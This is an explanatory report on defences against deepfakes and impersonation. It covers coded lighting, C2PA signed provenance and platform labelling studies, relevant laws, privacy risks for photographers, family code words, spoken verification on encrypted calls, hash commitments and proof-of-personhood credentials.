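The Moiré board uses no secret, so any viewer could run the test at home. A forger can also study the board, so the defence depends entirely on how hard its pattern is to render. VeriLight relies on a secret key, which doesn't become easier to guess as generators improve. The noise-coded lamp relies on both a secret code and the difficulty of rendering. If the code leaks, a forger still has to work out how each coded lamp would have lit the fake object, which is harder than faking an ordinary picture but still depends on rendering skill.

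Keeping the code secret makes it harder to convince the public. A venue that publishes its code to expose one fake also gives the code to anyone planning another fake of the same event. Michael and colleagues leave open who should have access to codes and how to present the evidence securely.

The holder's interests also matter. Schwartz and colleagues set aside the case in which somebody dismisses a real video as fake. But a politician caught saying something embarrassing might do that, and might also control the lamp. A venue or broadcaster would probably be a more credible holder than the speaker.

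A missing mark does not by itself prove that a recording is fake, because a genuine recording may lack a readable mark if the lamp was off, the camera was too far away, or somebody cropped out the marked area. Qing and colleagues make no claim about videos without their pattern. VeriLight treats a video without an intact signature as untrusted. That rule is sensible for an editor choosing between several clips of one speech, but it would be a bad way to decide that a witness's only clip is fake.

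None of these methods appears to be in regular use. The closest to field use was a public hackathon where Michael and colleagues ran their coded lamp, with permission from the speakers who were recorded. Columbia Technology Ventures' *Light-based signature platform for deepfake prevention* lists VeriLight as a university invention, and Schwartz and colleagues have published its code and building instructions. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the coded lamp was adapted from a commercial light costing under $50 and VeriLight's projector costs $299. A venue would also have to run the equipment at every event and keep its codes or keys safe for as long as anyone might dispute a recording.

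## Whether signed provenance reaches viewers

Signing cameras are already on sale, unlike coded lamps and striped badges. Their signatures help a viewer only if the signed record survives editing, publication and reposting, and someone then displays it.

| Stage | What should happen | What often happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | It signs the picture | The camera can't sign, or the photographer hasn't turned signing on |
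| Newsroom | Editing software adds its own signed record | A tool without C2PA support leaves a gap in the history |
| News website | The site publishes the file with its record | The site's servers recompress the picture, which breaks the hash |
| Social platform | It keeps the record and shows a label | It strips the record, or reads it and shows nothing |
| Reader | They open the record and understand it | They see no label, or think it proves more than it does |

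### Few signed pictures on news sites

The Pixel 10 is probably the largest source of signed photographs because it signs by default. Apple's Reference mode and Canon's system for newsrooms are optional. Nobody appears to publish counts of the signing devices in use or the photographs they sign.

Adobe Research says the industry group it helps lead has over 6,000 members, but few pictures on news sites carry C2PA records. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, crawls news sites around the world and checks their pictures for these records. Its *C2PA content credentials* lists 15 records among 6,845 pictures in July 2026, or 0.22%. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two, so none had been signed by a camera maker or news agency.

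The crawl can't show how many of the other 6,830 pictures once had a record and lost it. Canon had started its rollout only weeks earlier, so a newer crawl might find more records. One of the 15 records failed validation because the picture had changed after signing. IPTC says this typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes the file, so a publisher can break a signature without anyone editing the photograph.

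Other news organisations and public bodies are mostly at the trial stage. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) mention in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* that the BBC has shown credentials on a few articles. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a UK government trial on some of its own material in October 2026. Television broadcasters in Japan can't carry the records in the broadcast signal, according to Kodera (2026) in ITmedia News.

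Readers who look for provenance records have found few. In 2025 the software company Digimarc released a browser extension that displays them. PetaPixel tested it for two weeks, and *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) called it mostly useless, attributing this to patchy adoption of the standard rather than to the extension itself.

In November 2026 the New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments. It warned them by email that the program uses AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and may mark their pictures as AI-generated. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), Adobe's apps write C2PA labels automatically when someone uses certain generative tools, and users can't turn these labels off. The ban seems a sensible precaution, since readers who see "AI-generated"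 on a war photograph are unlikely to ask whether the AI only removed a speck of dust.

### How platforms treat the record

Independent tests of social platforms have so far used AI-generated files. In the first test, in 2025, the news site Indicator published 516 posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

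Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tools in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September 2026, they used ten tools to generate a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files because some tools make only pictures or only videos. They uploaded the files from new accounts and checked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

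| Platform | Labelled, Indicator | Labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% suggests real improvement, but the two tests used different tools, and 17 files from one account are a small sample. Instagram and YouTube also put some labels only in a post's description, which viewers have to open.

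Platforms missed some files partly because they look for different signals. IPTC explains that Meta's image generator uses a standard metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube were not reading. But C2PA records did not guarantee a label. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, and two months later it failed to label both OpenAI files, which carried C2PA records. Based on the signals that Rijsbosch and colleagues list for each tool, 38 uploads had a C2PA record, and the four platforms labelled 28 of them. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

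Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently added a new C2PA record to the files it had labelled. Someone who saves a picture from one platform and posts it on another will therefore usually share it without its provenance information.

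None of these tests included a photograph signed by a camera. Platforms probably strip provenance data from such photographs in much the same way, since they process uploads whatever their origin. They could well be worse at showing the data to viewers, because their published labelling rules concern AI content and there is nothing to warn about in a genuine photograph.

Labels were less common in ordinary feeds than in the upload test. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts they found by searching for topics such as floods, war and elections. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, and 14 of those had a platform label. The researchers probably missed the most convincing fakes, so the true share with a label may be lower.

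### Recovering a lost record

Two other techniques can reconnect a picture with its provenance manifest after somebody has stripped the manifest from the file. An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that can carry a reference number. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a picture's general appearance, so a resized copy should have the same or a similar code. Software can use either to look up a stored copy of the manifest in an online database.

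In their study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results that a validator could get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. They place high confidence in only 20 combinations, which come down to two situations:

1. The file still has its manifest, the signature is valid and the hash matches.
2. The manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file.

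Neither includes fingerprints, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint. Young and colleagues would leave fingerprint matches to human investigators. They also advise that public tools show only high-confidence results by default, because people may trust lower-confidence results too much.

The requirement for a matching hash limits when a watermark can restore provenance. If an app strips the manifest but leaves the picture data unchanged, the watermark can still be used to recover it. But a photograph that a platform has recompressed no longer matches its hash, so it would fall into the low-confidence group, and a validator following Microsoft's advice would not show the result to the public.

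A platform could avoid this by checking the record before compressing the file. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms add their own manifest when they alter an upload. Viewers would then have to trust the platform's account of the original, but that seems much better than losing the history.

Young and colleagues reserve their highest level of confidence for media signed in a secure data centre. They believe a conventional offline camera cannot reach that level because its owner may tamper with it. They recommend protected hardware inside the device, which the Pixel and the newest iPhones already have.

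An accurate provenance record can still mislead viewers. In what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack, someone makes a trivial AI edit to a real photograph, and its record then correctly shows that AI changed it. A crude label would lead viewers to dismiss the whole picture. The proposed remedy is to show the original beside the edited version and mark the area that changed. This would also help with the New York Times's problem, where the same thing happens by accident.

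### Two valid signals that disagree

Because separate programs check the manifest and the watermark, one file can pass both checks while carrying contradictory claims. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* demonstrated this with 500 AI-generated pictures, all containing a watermark that identified them as synthetic. The researchers gave each picture two alternative manifests, one that listed AI as its origin and one that listed only editing. Both were valid because C2PA's rules don't require a signer to disclose an AI origin.

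The Content Credentials Verify website identified one of these pictures as AI-generated when the researchers submitted it with its accurate manifest, but presented the same picture as edited by a person when they submitted it with the false one. The site did warn that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, but only because the researchers had made their own certificate.

They then built a checker that flags a picture if its watermark indicates AI and its manifest doesn't. It classified all 3,500 test files correctly. For 1,500 of these, the researchers had compressed the picture, cropped it or imitated a screenshot before signing, and the watermark survived every time.

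The perfect score shows that the comparison is easy when the watermark is strong and the checker knows which one to look for. The test covered only one kind of watermark and didn't include any platform's own systems. The study cites a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. For images from the rest, the misleading manifest might be the only signal.

A conflict also doesn't show which signal is wrong. Young and colleagues list the threat of a forger adding a watermark to a real photograph to make it look synthetic. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats a conflict as a reason for a reviewer to investigate, which seems right. A platform that automatically accepted the watermark would give forgers an easy way to discredit real pictures.

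### What labels do to readers

The largest experiment on news readers found that provenance labels increase trust. In late 2024, Trattner and colleagues showed previews of news articles to 6,114 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway. Some previews had no label. Others had a Content Credentials logo, a summary of where the picture came from, or a full panel that also described checks and edits. This table shows the average change on seven-point scales compared with no label:

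| Label | Credibility of the pictures | Trust in the news source |
|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Source details | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full panel | +0.77 | +0.50 |

The logo alone had no effect on trust in the American sources. Sources that people trusted less to begin with gained slightly more trust from the labels, which benefits an unpopular newspaper whether or not it is honest.

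The study could not test whether labels help people tell real pictures from fakes, because it used no AI-generated pictures. The researchers also made up some provenance details when the real ones weren't available, and used the same placeholder text for the edits. Readers still found the labels persuasive, which suggests that detailed labels reassure people whether or not the details are true.

Kaptur, a blog about visual media, reports that the same group ran a smaller study of labels in a working news recommender with 202 readers. Trust in the picture did not change, but trust in the article rose. This suggests that the labels can reassure readers about the text, even though a picture's history is no evidence for the text beside it.

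Labels that identify AI content have the opposite purpose to signed provenance, and they do lower belief. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them real photographs and half AI-generated or altered. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label took about 0.09 off people's belief that the event had happened. The effect was almost the same whether the label read "AI-generated" or "Misleading", so people seem to have treated both as a general warning.

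People who had seen labels also believed the unlabelled pictures slightly more, by 0.019. The increase was clear for real photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled fakes (0.011), though the study was too small to show that the two increases differ. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a more worrying version of this effect, in which participants relied on AI labels so heavily that they were more inclined to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures and less inclined to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI pictures.

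*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) provides the closest evidence on whether people will come to distrust genuine photographs that have no signature. In the study, 595 people in the US and UK viewed an imitation Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with it. Some of the provenance records were incomplete. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, people trusted media with incomplete records less, sometimes even when the media were true.

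Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated. This belief reduced both demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality by about 10 percentage points, and labels did little to correct the mistake.

Nobody seems to have tested a feed in which most real photographs are signed and an unsigned picture would stand out. Young and colleagues expect scepticism towards unsigned pictures to grow as signing spreads.

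### What the law requires

Most new laws deal with marking AI content. California's AI Transparency Act goes further and covers platforms and cameras. These are the main dates, with California's as Young and colleagues gave them in January 2026 and the EU's from Rijsbosch and colleagues:

| Date | Law | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | California | AI providers must put a hidden disclosure in generated content and offer users a visible one |
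| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | AI providers must mark generated content in machine-readable form, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it |
| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act | The four-month grace period for AI systems already on the market ends |
| January 2027 | California | Large platforms must detect provenance data, show it and, where technically feasible, keep it |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders sold in the state must offer users the option of adding provenance data |

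The platform rule matters most for signed photographs. It covers data showing either that a camera captured a picture or that AI made it, and it requires platforms to let users inspect the record. If platforms comply fully, the stripping that Rijsbosch and colleagues observed should become much less common, at least in California. The rule's effect will depend heavily on how courts and regulators interpret "technically feasible".

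Young and colleagues worry that the rule is too broad in another way, because it refers to data that follow any widely adopted standard. That could include ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit. A platform might then show a forged date as prominently as a signed one. Signed records also have faults, such as the optional revocation checks that Golaszewski and colleagues criticised, but unsigned metadata offers no protection.

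EU law puts less direct pressure on platforms. The Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as an optional measure. Guidance on elections recommends keeping labels on posts when people reshare them. The AI Act doesn't require people to disclose deepfakes they make for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so many of the fakes in social feeds may carry no disclosure from their makers.

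### Photographers who need to stay anonymous

Police can also read a provenance record that reaches every viewer. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines this danger for journalists, human rights defenders and documentary makers. Masnick (2026) quotes one of its scenarios in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. A filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name during setup. She later films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad. The software has attached her name to the file by default, and the option to prevent this is in an advanced menu she has never opened.

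With names removed, places, times and device details from months of published pictures can still reveal a photographer's movements, even when no single record is sensitive. Viewers may also leave a trace when they check a picture.

The strongest objection is that a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their pictures may carry verified credentials. The WITNESS report notes that this would need no change to C2PA's specification, which doesn't prohibit compulsory identity claims. Linking commercial and government identity systems to C2PA is also technically realistic, since the World Privacy Forum has reviewed ways to do it.

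C2PA's supporters reply that identity is optional in the standard and that C2PA has itself assessed possible harms, including those to human rights and privacy. A signature can also prove capture without naming the photographer, as the Pixel's single-use certificates and Apple's shared signature do. California's camera rule gives users the option to sign but doesn't require it.

These replies deal well with careless software but hardly at all with a hostile government, which can ban unsigned news pictures. WITNESS has worked on the standard from inside the coalition and doesn't conclude that signing should stop. Its *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* argues for civil society participation and for oversight that continues after a standard is published. According to WITNESS (2026), the surveillance report also proposes red lines and asks for safeguards before anyone is harmed.

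People could also be forced in practice to attach provenance records, even without a law. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that people will keep stripping records from AI content unless checkers treat a missing record as grounds for suspicion, which would mean attaching records to real pictures as well. But a witness who strips a record to protect herself would then look like a forger. Young and colleagues want other evidence to count in such cases, and give the example of bystanders who film human rights abuses without any provenance tools. An editor can look for such evidence by contacting the witness or comparing her footage with other recordings, but this would be much harder for a platform that sorts millions of uploads automatically.

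## Secrets agreed in advance

People who know each other can often check a call without signed files or special cameras, because they share knowledge that an impostor lacks. In 2024 an executive at Ferrari took a call from someone who sounded like Benedetto Vigna, the carmaker's chief executive. The caller had Vigna's southern Italian accent and asked for help with an urgent, confidential transaction, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that the call then ended abruptly.

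A voice converter changes how an impostor sounds but not what he knows, so even a perfect copy of Vigna's voice would not have supplied the title. Recognising the voice, on the other hand, proves little. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a study in which listeners took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time. (Better AI could still help an impostor research his target, so the answer must not be anywhere he can look it up.)

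The Ferrari executive asked his question because he had noticed slight mechanical intonations, and he might never have asked if the clone had been better. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), who held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94, raised the same problem in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*. Shared knowledge helps only those who realise that a call is suspicious. Better generators remove the usual reason for asking for the secret, even though the secret itself is no weaker. A family can get round this by asking for it whenever a caller wants money, however genuine the voice sounds.

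### Setting up a code word

1. **Choose.** The family picks a word or phrase at random. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US nonprofit, advises against common words, birthdays and pet names. Experts quoted by CBS News also rule out street names and old schools.
2. **Share.** Relatives tell each other the word in person and keep it offline. They use a different one with colleagues or friends.
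3. **Ask.** When a caller wants money or secrecy, the person who answered asks for the word and gives no hints.
4. **Call back.** If the caller can't supply it, the relative hangs up and dials a number they already had, not the one that the call came from.
5. **Replace.** The family picks a new word once anyone has said the old one on a call.

Two words drawn at random from a list of 2,048 give

2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304

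possible phrases, so a single guess has about a 1 in 4.2 million chance of being right. That would be a poor password for a website, because a computer could test every phrase in moments if it got hold of the stored password data. On the phone, each guess takes a few seconds and a relative hears it. Even three guesses would succeed only about once in 1.4 million calls.

Pet names are much weaker, particularly against a fraudster who calls many families and tries one guess on each. Suppose that one family in 100 uses the most popular pet name:

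| Secret | Chance that one guess is right | Expected successes in a million calls |
|---|---|---|
| Two random words | 1 in 4.2 million | 0.24 |
| One random word | 1 in 2,048 | 488 |
| A pet's name, guessed blindly | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

If the family has posted pictures of the dog with its name, the impostor doesn't need to guess. The figures for random words also hold only if the words are drawn at random. People who make up their own phrase tend to choose familiar words, which improves a guesser's chances by an unknown amount.

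### How a code word fails

A code word works like a password because the right answer is the same on every call. Anyone who overhears it can use it later, and so can an impostor who tricks a relative into saying it first. The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* warns that safe words may be compromised, and a family might not find out until someone misuses theirs.

A one-time answer is safer because an eavesdropper cannot reuse it. For example, relatives could memorise three phrases and drop each one after using it, or ask about a different shared memory every time. This provides some of the freshness of a random challenge.

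Neither kind of answer prevents a relay attack, in which an impostor in contact with both relatives at once gets the answer from one and repeats it to the other. A one-time answer limits the damage to that call. Hanging up and calling back usually removes the impostor from the conversation.

Stress is harder to plan for. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes the kind of call that leaves a parent little time to think. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion told Arshad that a familiar voice lowers people's defences, and recommended a safe word. But the parent has to remember to ask for it, and a daughter in real trouble may be too frightened to recall it. A wrong answer is therefore a good reason to call back, but it doesn't prove fraud. The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends regular practice, which should help,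 though nobody appears to have measured how often families remember their word in an emergency.

Code words suit people who can't use other checks. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks for blind and low-vision people, describes a participant whose family agreed on code words without official guidance after older people she knew received fake emergency calls. Another participant pointed out that blind people can't use many visual checks and so depend on voices, which AI can now copy.

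### Personal questions and callbacks

Asking a caller a personal question needs no preparation. A woman in the focus groups run by LaRubbio and colleagues got a call from a supposed grandson, who seemed hurt that she didn't know his name. She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

It was a weak question, since a caller who knew the names would have had at least a one in three chance of guessing right. It worked because this caller hadn't prepared or didn't want to risk a guess. He may not have used AI either, but shared knowledge works just as well against an ordinary liar. A prepared impostor is more dangerous. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* described fraudsters who used details from data breaches to seem legitimate to her boyfriend. The best questions are probably about something recent and dull that neither person would post or email, such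 as what they ate the last time they met.

Calling back relies on a phone number that the two people exchanged earlier, rather than on what the caller knows. It works only if the impostor doesn't control that number. A call to head office exposed the Arup fraud this way, but too late to prevent it. Calling back is also the easiest rule for a firm to write down, because staff don't have to judge a voice or an answer. CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026) advises small firms to phone a supplier before paying into a new account, using a verified number instead of the one on the invoice.

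Callbacks fail when nobody picks up. Some of the older people in the focus groups worried that they might not reach their relatives immediately. Others ignored unknown callers and so missed urgent medical messages. One suggested asking the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency, then phoning that person.

Banks can use a similar check to prove their identity to customers. CommBank's CallerCheck lets a customer who gets a call from the bank trigger a security message in the bank's app. An impostor on the phone can't produce that message by sounding like a bank employee.

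### Reading words aloud on an encrypted call

Encrypted calls need protection against someone who secretly relays the conversation between two callers. *Isolated-Word Confusion Metrics and the PGPfone Alphabet* gives the example of a hotel employee who reroutes a guest's call. When the guest, Alice, tries to call her friend Bob, she reaches the employee, who phones Bob and relays the conversation. Both halves of the call are encrypted, but the employee can hear everything.

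PGPfone, an early program for encrypted calls, countered this by having the callers read words to each other. Each phone calculates the words, now called a short authentication string, from the encryption key it has just agreed on. If nobody is in the middle, both phones have the same key and display the same words. The hotel employee would have agreed on one key with Alice and another with Bob, so Alice and Bob would almost certainly see different words. ZRTP, an internet standard since 2011, works this way.

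For a string of k bits, the chance that the two strings match despite an eavesdropper is

2⁻ᵏ

Two words, each from a list of 256, carry 16 bits, so the chance is 1 in 65,536.

The string need not be secret, but Alice has to be sure that Bob is the one reading it. Although the method uses cryptography, it therefore relies on her recognising his voice, which generators can now imitate.

In *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, Shirvanian and Saxena (2014) tested this with 30 people, who listened to a few recordings of a speaker and then judged whether a short string came from the same person. They accepted the genuine voice 55% of the time and a different speaker 18% of the time. They accepted one kind of imitation 51% of the time and another 78% of the time, more often than the genuine voice. The task was difficult because background noise varied between recordings and most of the listeners were not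 native English speakers. Video didn't help much, since only two participants noticed that a speaker's lips didn't match the string.

In a later, larger study, *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2015), 128 people made a call through a web browser, listened to a speaker for a minute and then compared spoken words with words on the screen. Half compared two words at a time and half compared four. They were supposed to accept a string of words only if both the words and the voice matched.

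| What the participants heard | Wrong answers, two words | Wrong answers, four words |
|---|---|---|
| Right words, right speaker | 22% | 25% |
| Every word wrong, right speaker | 26% | 32% |
| One word wrong, right speaker | About 30% | 52% |
| Right words, different speaker | 40% | 38% |
| Right words, imitated voice | 44% | 39% |

Four words make an accidental match 65,536 times less likely than two, but people were worse at noticing wrong words when they had four to compare. The 52% error rate applies to calls where three of the four words match, which would happen by chance only about once in 4.2 million calls. With an eavesdropper on the line, every word would normally be wrong. In that case the error rate rose only from 26% with two words to 32% with four, though the two rates come from different groups of people.

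Listeners in both studies had only just heard the voices for the first time. A mother should do better with her son's voice, but the imitations came from software that is now more than a decade old. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with relatives and current voice clones.

In the system that Shirvanian and Saxena later described in *CCCP* (2017), the caller still reads the string aloud, but software transcribes and compares it, according to their research group, the SPIES Lab. This stops people from overlooking a wrong word but doesn't identify the speaker. *VOICE-ZEUS* (Alatawi and Saxena, 2023) reports that Zoom's spoken code check is also open to impersonation. Apps can have ordinary software faults too. *Wiretapping End-to-End Encrypted VoIP Calls* examines common ZRTP apps and describes a critical fault found in the process.

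### Comparing keys once

Messaging apps can avoid a check on every call by giving each user a lasting key. Two contacts compare a code calculated from their keys, and the app then stores the result. WhatsApp and Signal display the code as 60 digits in 12 groups of five, according to *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023).

People make far more errors comparing these codes when they are apart than when they are together. Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, tested 25 young, educated people on the methods used in popular apps. When the two phones were side by side, errors were negligible. When the code arrived remotely, for example by text message, participants accepted 13% to 40% of wrong codes, with the lowest rate for images and the highest for numbers. They also rejected about 20%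 of correct codes with every remote method except reading aloud.

This is probably because a remote user has to switch between two apps on one small screen and remember digits. When only one digit differed, people accepted the wrong number about 60% of the time. However, an eavesdropper could hardly match the other 59 digits by luck and would have to tamper with the message carrying the code. Ordinary users would probably do worse than the participants, who knew they were taking part in a security test and had nothing else to do.

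Word-based codes don't clearly solve the problem. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints* (2021) reports a study in which 62 people compared such codes by eye and by ear. They considered the more effective method less usable.

Scanning a QR code in person avoids most of these errors because the app makes the comparison and nobody has to judge a voice. Afterwards, the app checks that each message or call comes from a device with the right private key, which a voice clone can't supply.

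The key identifies a device, though, not the person holding it. A thief with an unlocked phone passes the check, and so does a real colleague acting under threat. An impostor who calls from a new account also has a valid key, and the call is properly encrypted, so the recipient has to notice that this isn't the account they verified. When a friend buys a new phone, the key usually changes, and the two of them should compare codes again. Since most changes are innocent, many people probably ignore the warning that a key has changed.

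### Committing to a file without showing it

A hash commitment lets someone prove later that they already had a particular file or statement today. They calculate

h = Hash(r, m)

where m is the content and r is a long random number. They publish h now and keep m and r private. When they eventually reveal both, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether it gives h. Finding different content with the same hash is practically impossible, so they can't swap the file in the meantime.

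The random number keeps short content secret. If m were only "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

Suppose a broadcaster records an interview on Monday and publishes h the same day. In the spring, an altered version spreads online. The broadcaster releases the original file and r, and their match with h shows that this exact file existed on Monday, provided that people trust the date on which h appeared. A timestamp on a signed photograph similarly shows that the photograph existed by a certain date. But the commitment doesn't show that the interview took place, because the file could be a deepfake made on Sunday.

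People can also mislead readers by choosing which commitments to reveal. Someone who publishes hashes of ten different forecasts can reveal only the one that came true. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments the person made, which they can't learn from a single revealed file.

ZRTP, a protocol for encrypted calls, uses the same idea. One phone commits to its part of the key exchange before it sees the other phone's part. Without this step, an eavesdropper's computer could try different values until both callers' strings matched, which would take almost no time for a 16-bit string. The commitment limits the eavesdropper to one guess per call, so a string of two words is long enough.

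### Official advice and what people do

The FBI (2024) recommends creating a secret word or phrase with family members. It also gives tips for spotting fakes by eye and ear, such as looking for distorted hands. In the UK, Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* campaign promotes secret phrases in support of a Home Office campaign against fraud.

Most families haven't acted on this advice. CommBank surveyed 1,988 Australians in September 2025 and found that 74% thought they should set up a safe word, but only 20% had. Malwarebytes' *Face Value* (2026) reports a similar share, 18%, among 1,500 adults in the United States, the UK, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although 81% worried about someone stealing a relative's likeness. Malwarebytes sells security software, but its result is close to CommBank's, so a figure of about one in five is fairly believable. Neither survey reports how many of those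 words would be hard to guess.

Many of the older people who spoke to LaRubbio and colleagues already had a family code word. They all lived in one independent living facility in the north-eastern United States, so they may not be typical.

There is less evidence about firms. In CommBank's research, 55% of small businesses said they had cross-checked a supplier's payment details in the previous six months. That figure would include a firm that checked once and paid every other invoice unchecked. Comparable figures for large companies, or for firms that use code words, don't seem to be available.

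No published trial appears to have measured how much money or how many people any of these habits protect. The Ferrari and grandson cases show that a question can work, but people are more likely to share such stories when the question succeeds. CommBank's *Why scams still succeed*, based on a survey and experiment with 3,157 Australians in January 2026, found that people who avoided scams most often did so by spotting warning signs, remembering advice or verifying the request. This finding is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't separate code words or callbacks from other kinds of checking.

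Some people may not use a check even when they have doubts. In a survey of more than 3,000 UK adults for Starling Bank, reported by CNN (2024), 8% said they would send a friend or relative whatever they asked for, even if the call seemed strange. In the same survey, 46% didn't know that voice-cloning scams existed.

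## Credentials that vouch for one real person

Code words and exchanged keys work between people who already know each other. Websites mostly deal with strangers, and often they only need to know that each account belongs to a different human, not who that human is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2017 US consultation on net neutrality, which bots flooded with almost 18 million comments. The agency could have prevented this without learning anyone's name if it had been able to limit each person to one comment.

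Proof-of-personhood systems try to make such limits possible. They defend against Sybil attacks, in which one party opens many accounts to pose as many people.

### Enrolment, credential and check

1. **Enrolment.** The applicant gives an issuer evidence that they are a living person who hasn't enrolled before. The evidence could be a passport, an iris scan or attendance at a gathering.
2. **Credential.** The issuer grants one credential. In a typical design, the applicant's phone generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and adds the public one to the issuer's list.
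3. **Check.** A website or app asks for proof. The phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof that its private key matches one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one.

Adler and colleagues set two aims for such a system. First, each issuer should give a person only one credential and take steps against theft and transfer, for example by making credentials expire. Second, use should be unlinkable, meaning that each service knows the holder only by a pseudonym and nobody can connect the pseudonyms from different services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

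They argue that AI can't defeat this arrangement because it can't pass as a person offline and can't break modern cryptography. The offline part depends on how the issuer checks applicants. A passport is good evidence because its holder once had to go through official steps in person. But an issuer that accepts a photograph of the passport and a selfie has all the weaknesses of remote liveness checks.

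A successful check proves that a human enrolled and that whoever is online now has access to that human's secret. It doesn't prove that the human wrote the account's posts, because someone can enrol and then let a chatbot write them all. The credential also isn't tied to the content of a video, so an account with valid proof of personhood can still post a deepfake.

### How a service spots a second account

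If the proof hides which credential somebody holds, a service needs another way to notice that the same person has come back for a second account. The usual solution is a nullifier, a number that the phone calculates from the holder's secret s and the name of the service:

N = Hash(s, service)

The same inputs always give the same result, while a different service name gives an unrelated one. Here is an invented example with shortened values:

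| Where Alice uses her credential | Nullifier | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|
| Forum, first account | 7c41… | A new person |
| Forum, second account | 7c41… | This person already has an account |
| Ticket shop | e09b… | A new person |

The forum can't work out Alice's secret from 7c41…, and comparing values with the ticket shop doesn't help because the two values have nothing visible in common. Alice can't make up a new number either, because her phone has to prove, again in zero knowledge, that it calculated the nullifier from the secret behind a valid credential. Adler and colleagues trace the idea to digital cash, where similar values stop people from spending the same coin twice.

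A service can allow more than one account per person by counting how often a nullifier appears. It could also include the date in the nullifier's calculation, which would give everyone a new allowance each day. This would make it impossible to link a person's visits on different days, but it would also prevent the service from recognizing someone it had banned the day before.

With a permanent nullifier, a forum can ban Alice effectively without knowing who she is. If it blocks 7c41…, she can't return under another name unless she gets a new credential with a new secret. People lose phones, so the issuer sometimes has to replace credentials, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that easy replacement weakens the one-per-person limit. The issuer should at least cancel the old credential, but first it has to know which one was Alice's. It therefore has to store a link between her and her credential,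 or use a substitute such as a backup code.

### Ways to make sure nobody enrols twice

| Method | What stops a second credential | Does better AI weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | The state gives each person one identity, and the issuer marks it as used | Yes for photographed documents, hardly for signed chips |
| Iris scans | The issuer compares each new scan with all the earlier ones | Not much, if the scanner is trustworthy |
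| Social vouching | Members refuse to approve a person twice | Yes, if they judge people by video |
| Simultaneous online tests | Nobody can take many tests at once | Yes, once software can pass the test |
| Simultaneous gatherings | Nobody can be in two places at once | Hardly |

Government documents are the simplest starting point. An issuer can record that somebody has used a particular passport number without recording which credential that person received. The limit of one credential per person is only as reliable as the document, and Adler and colleagues note that passports are harder to collect than library cards.

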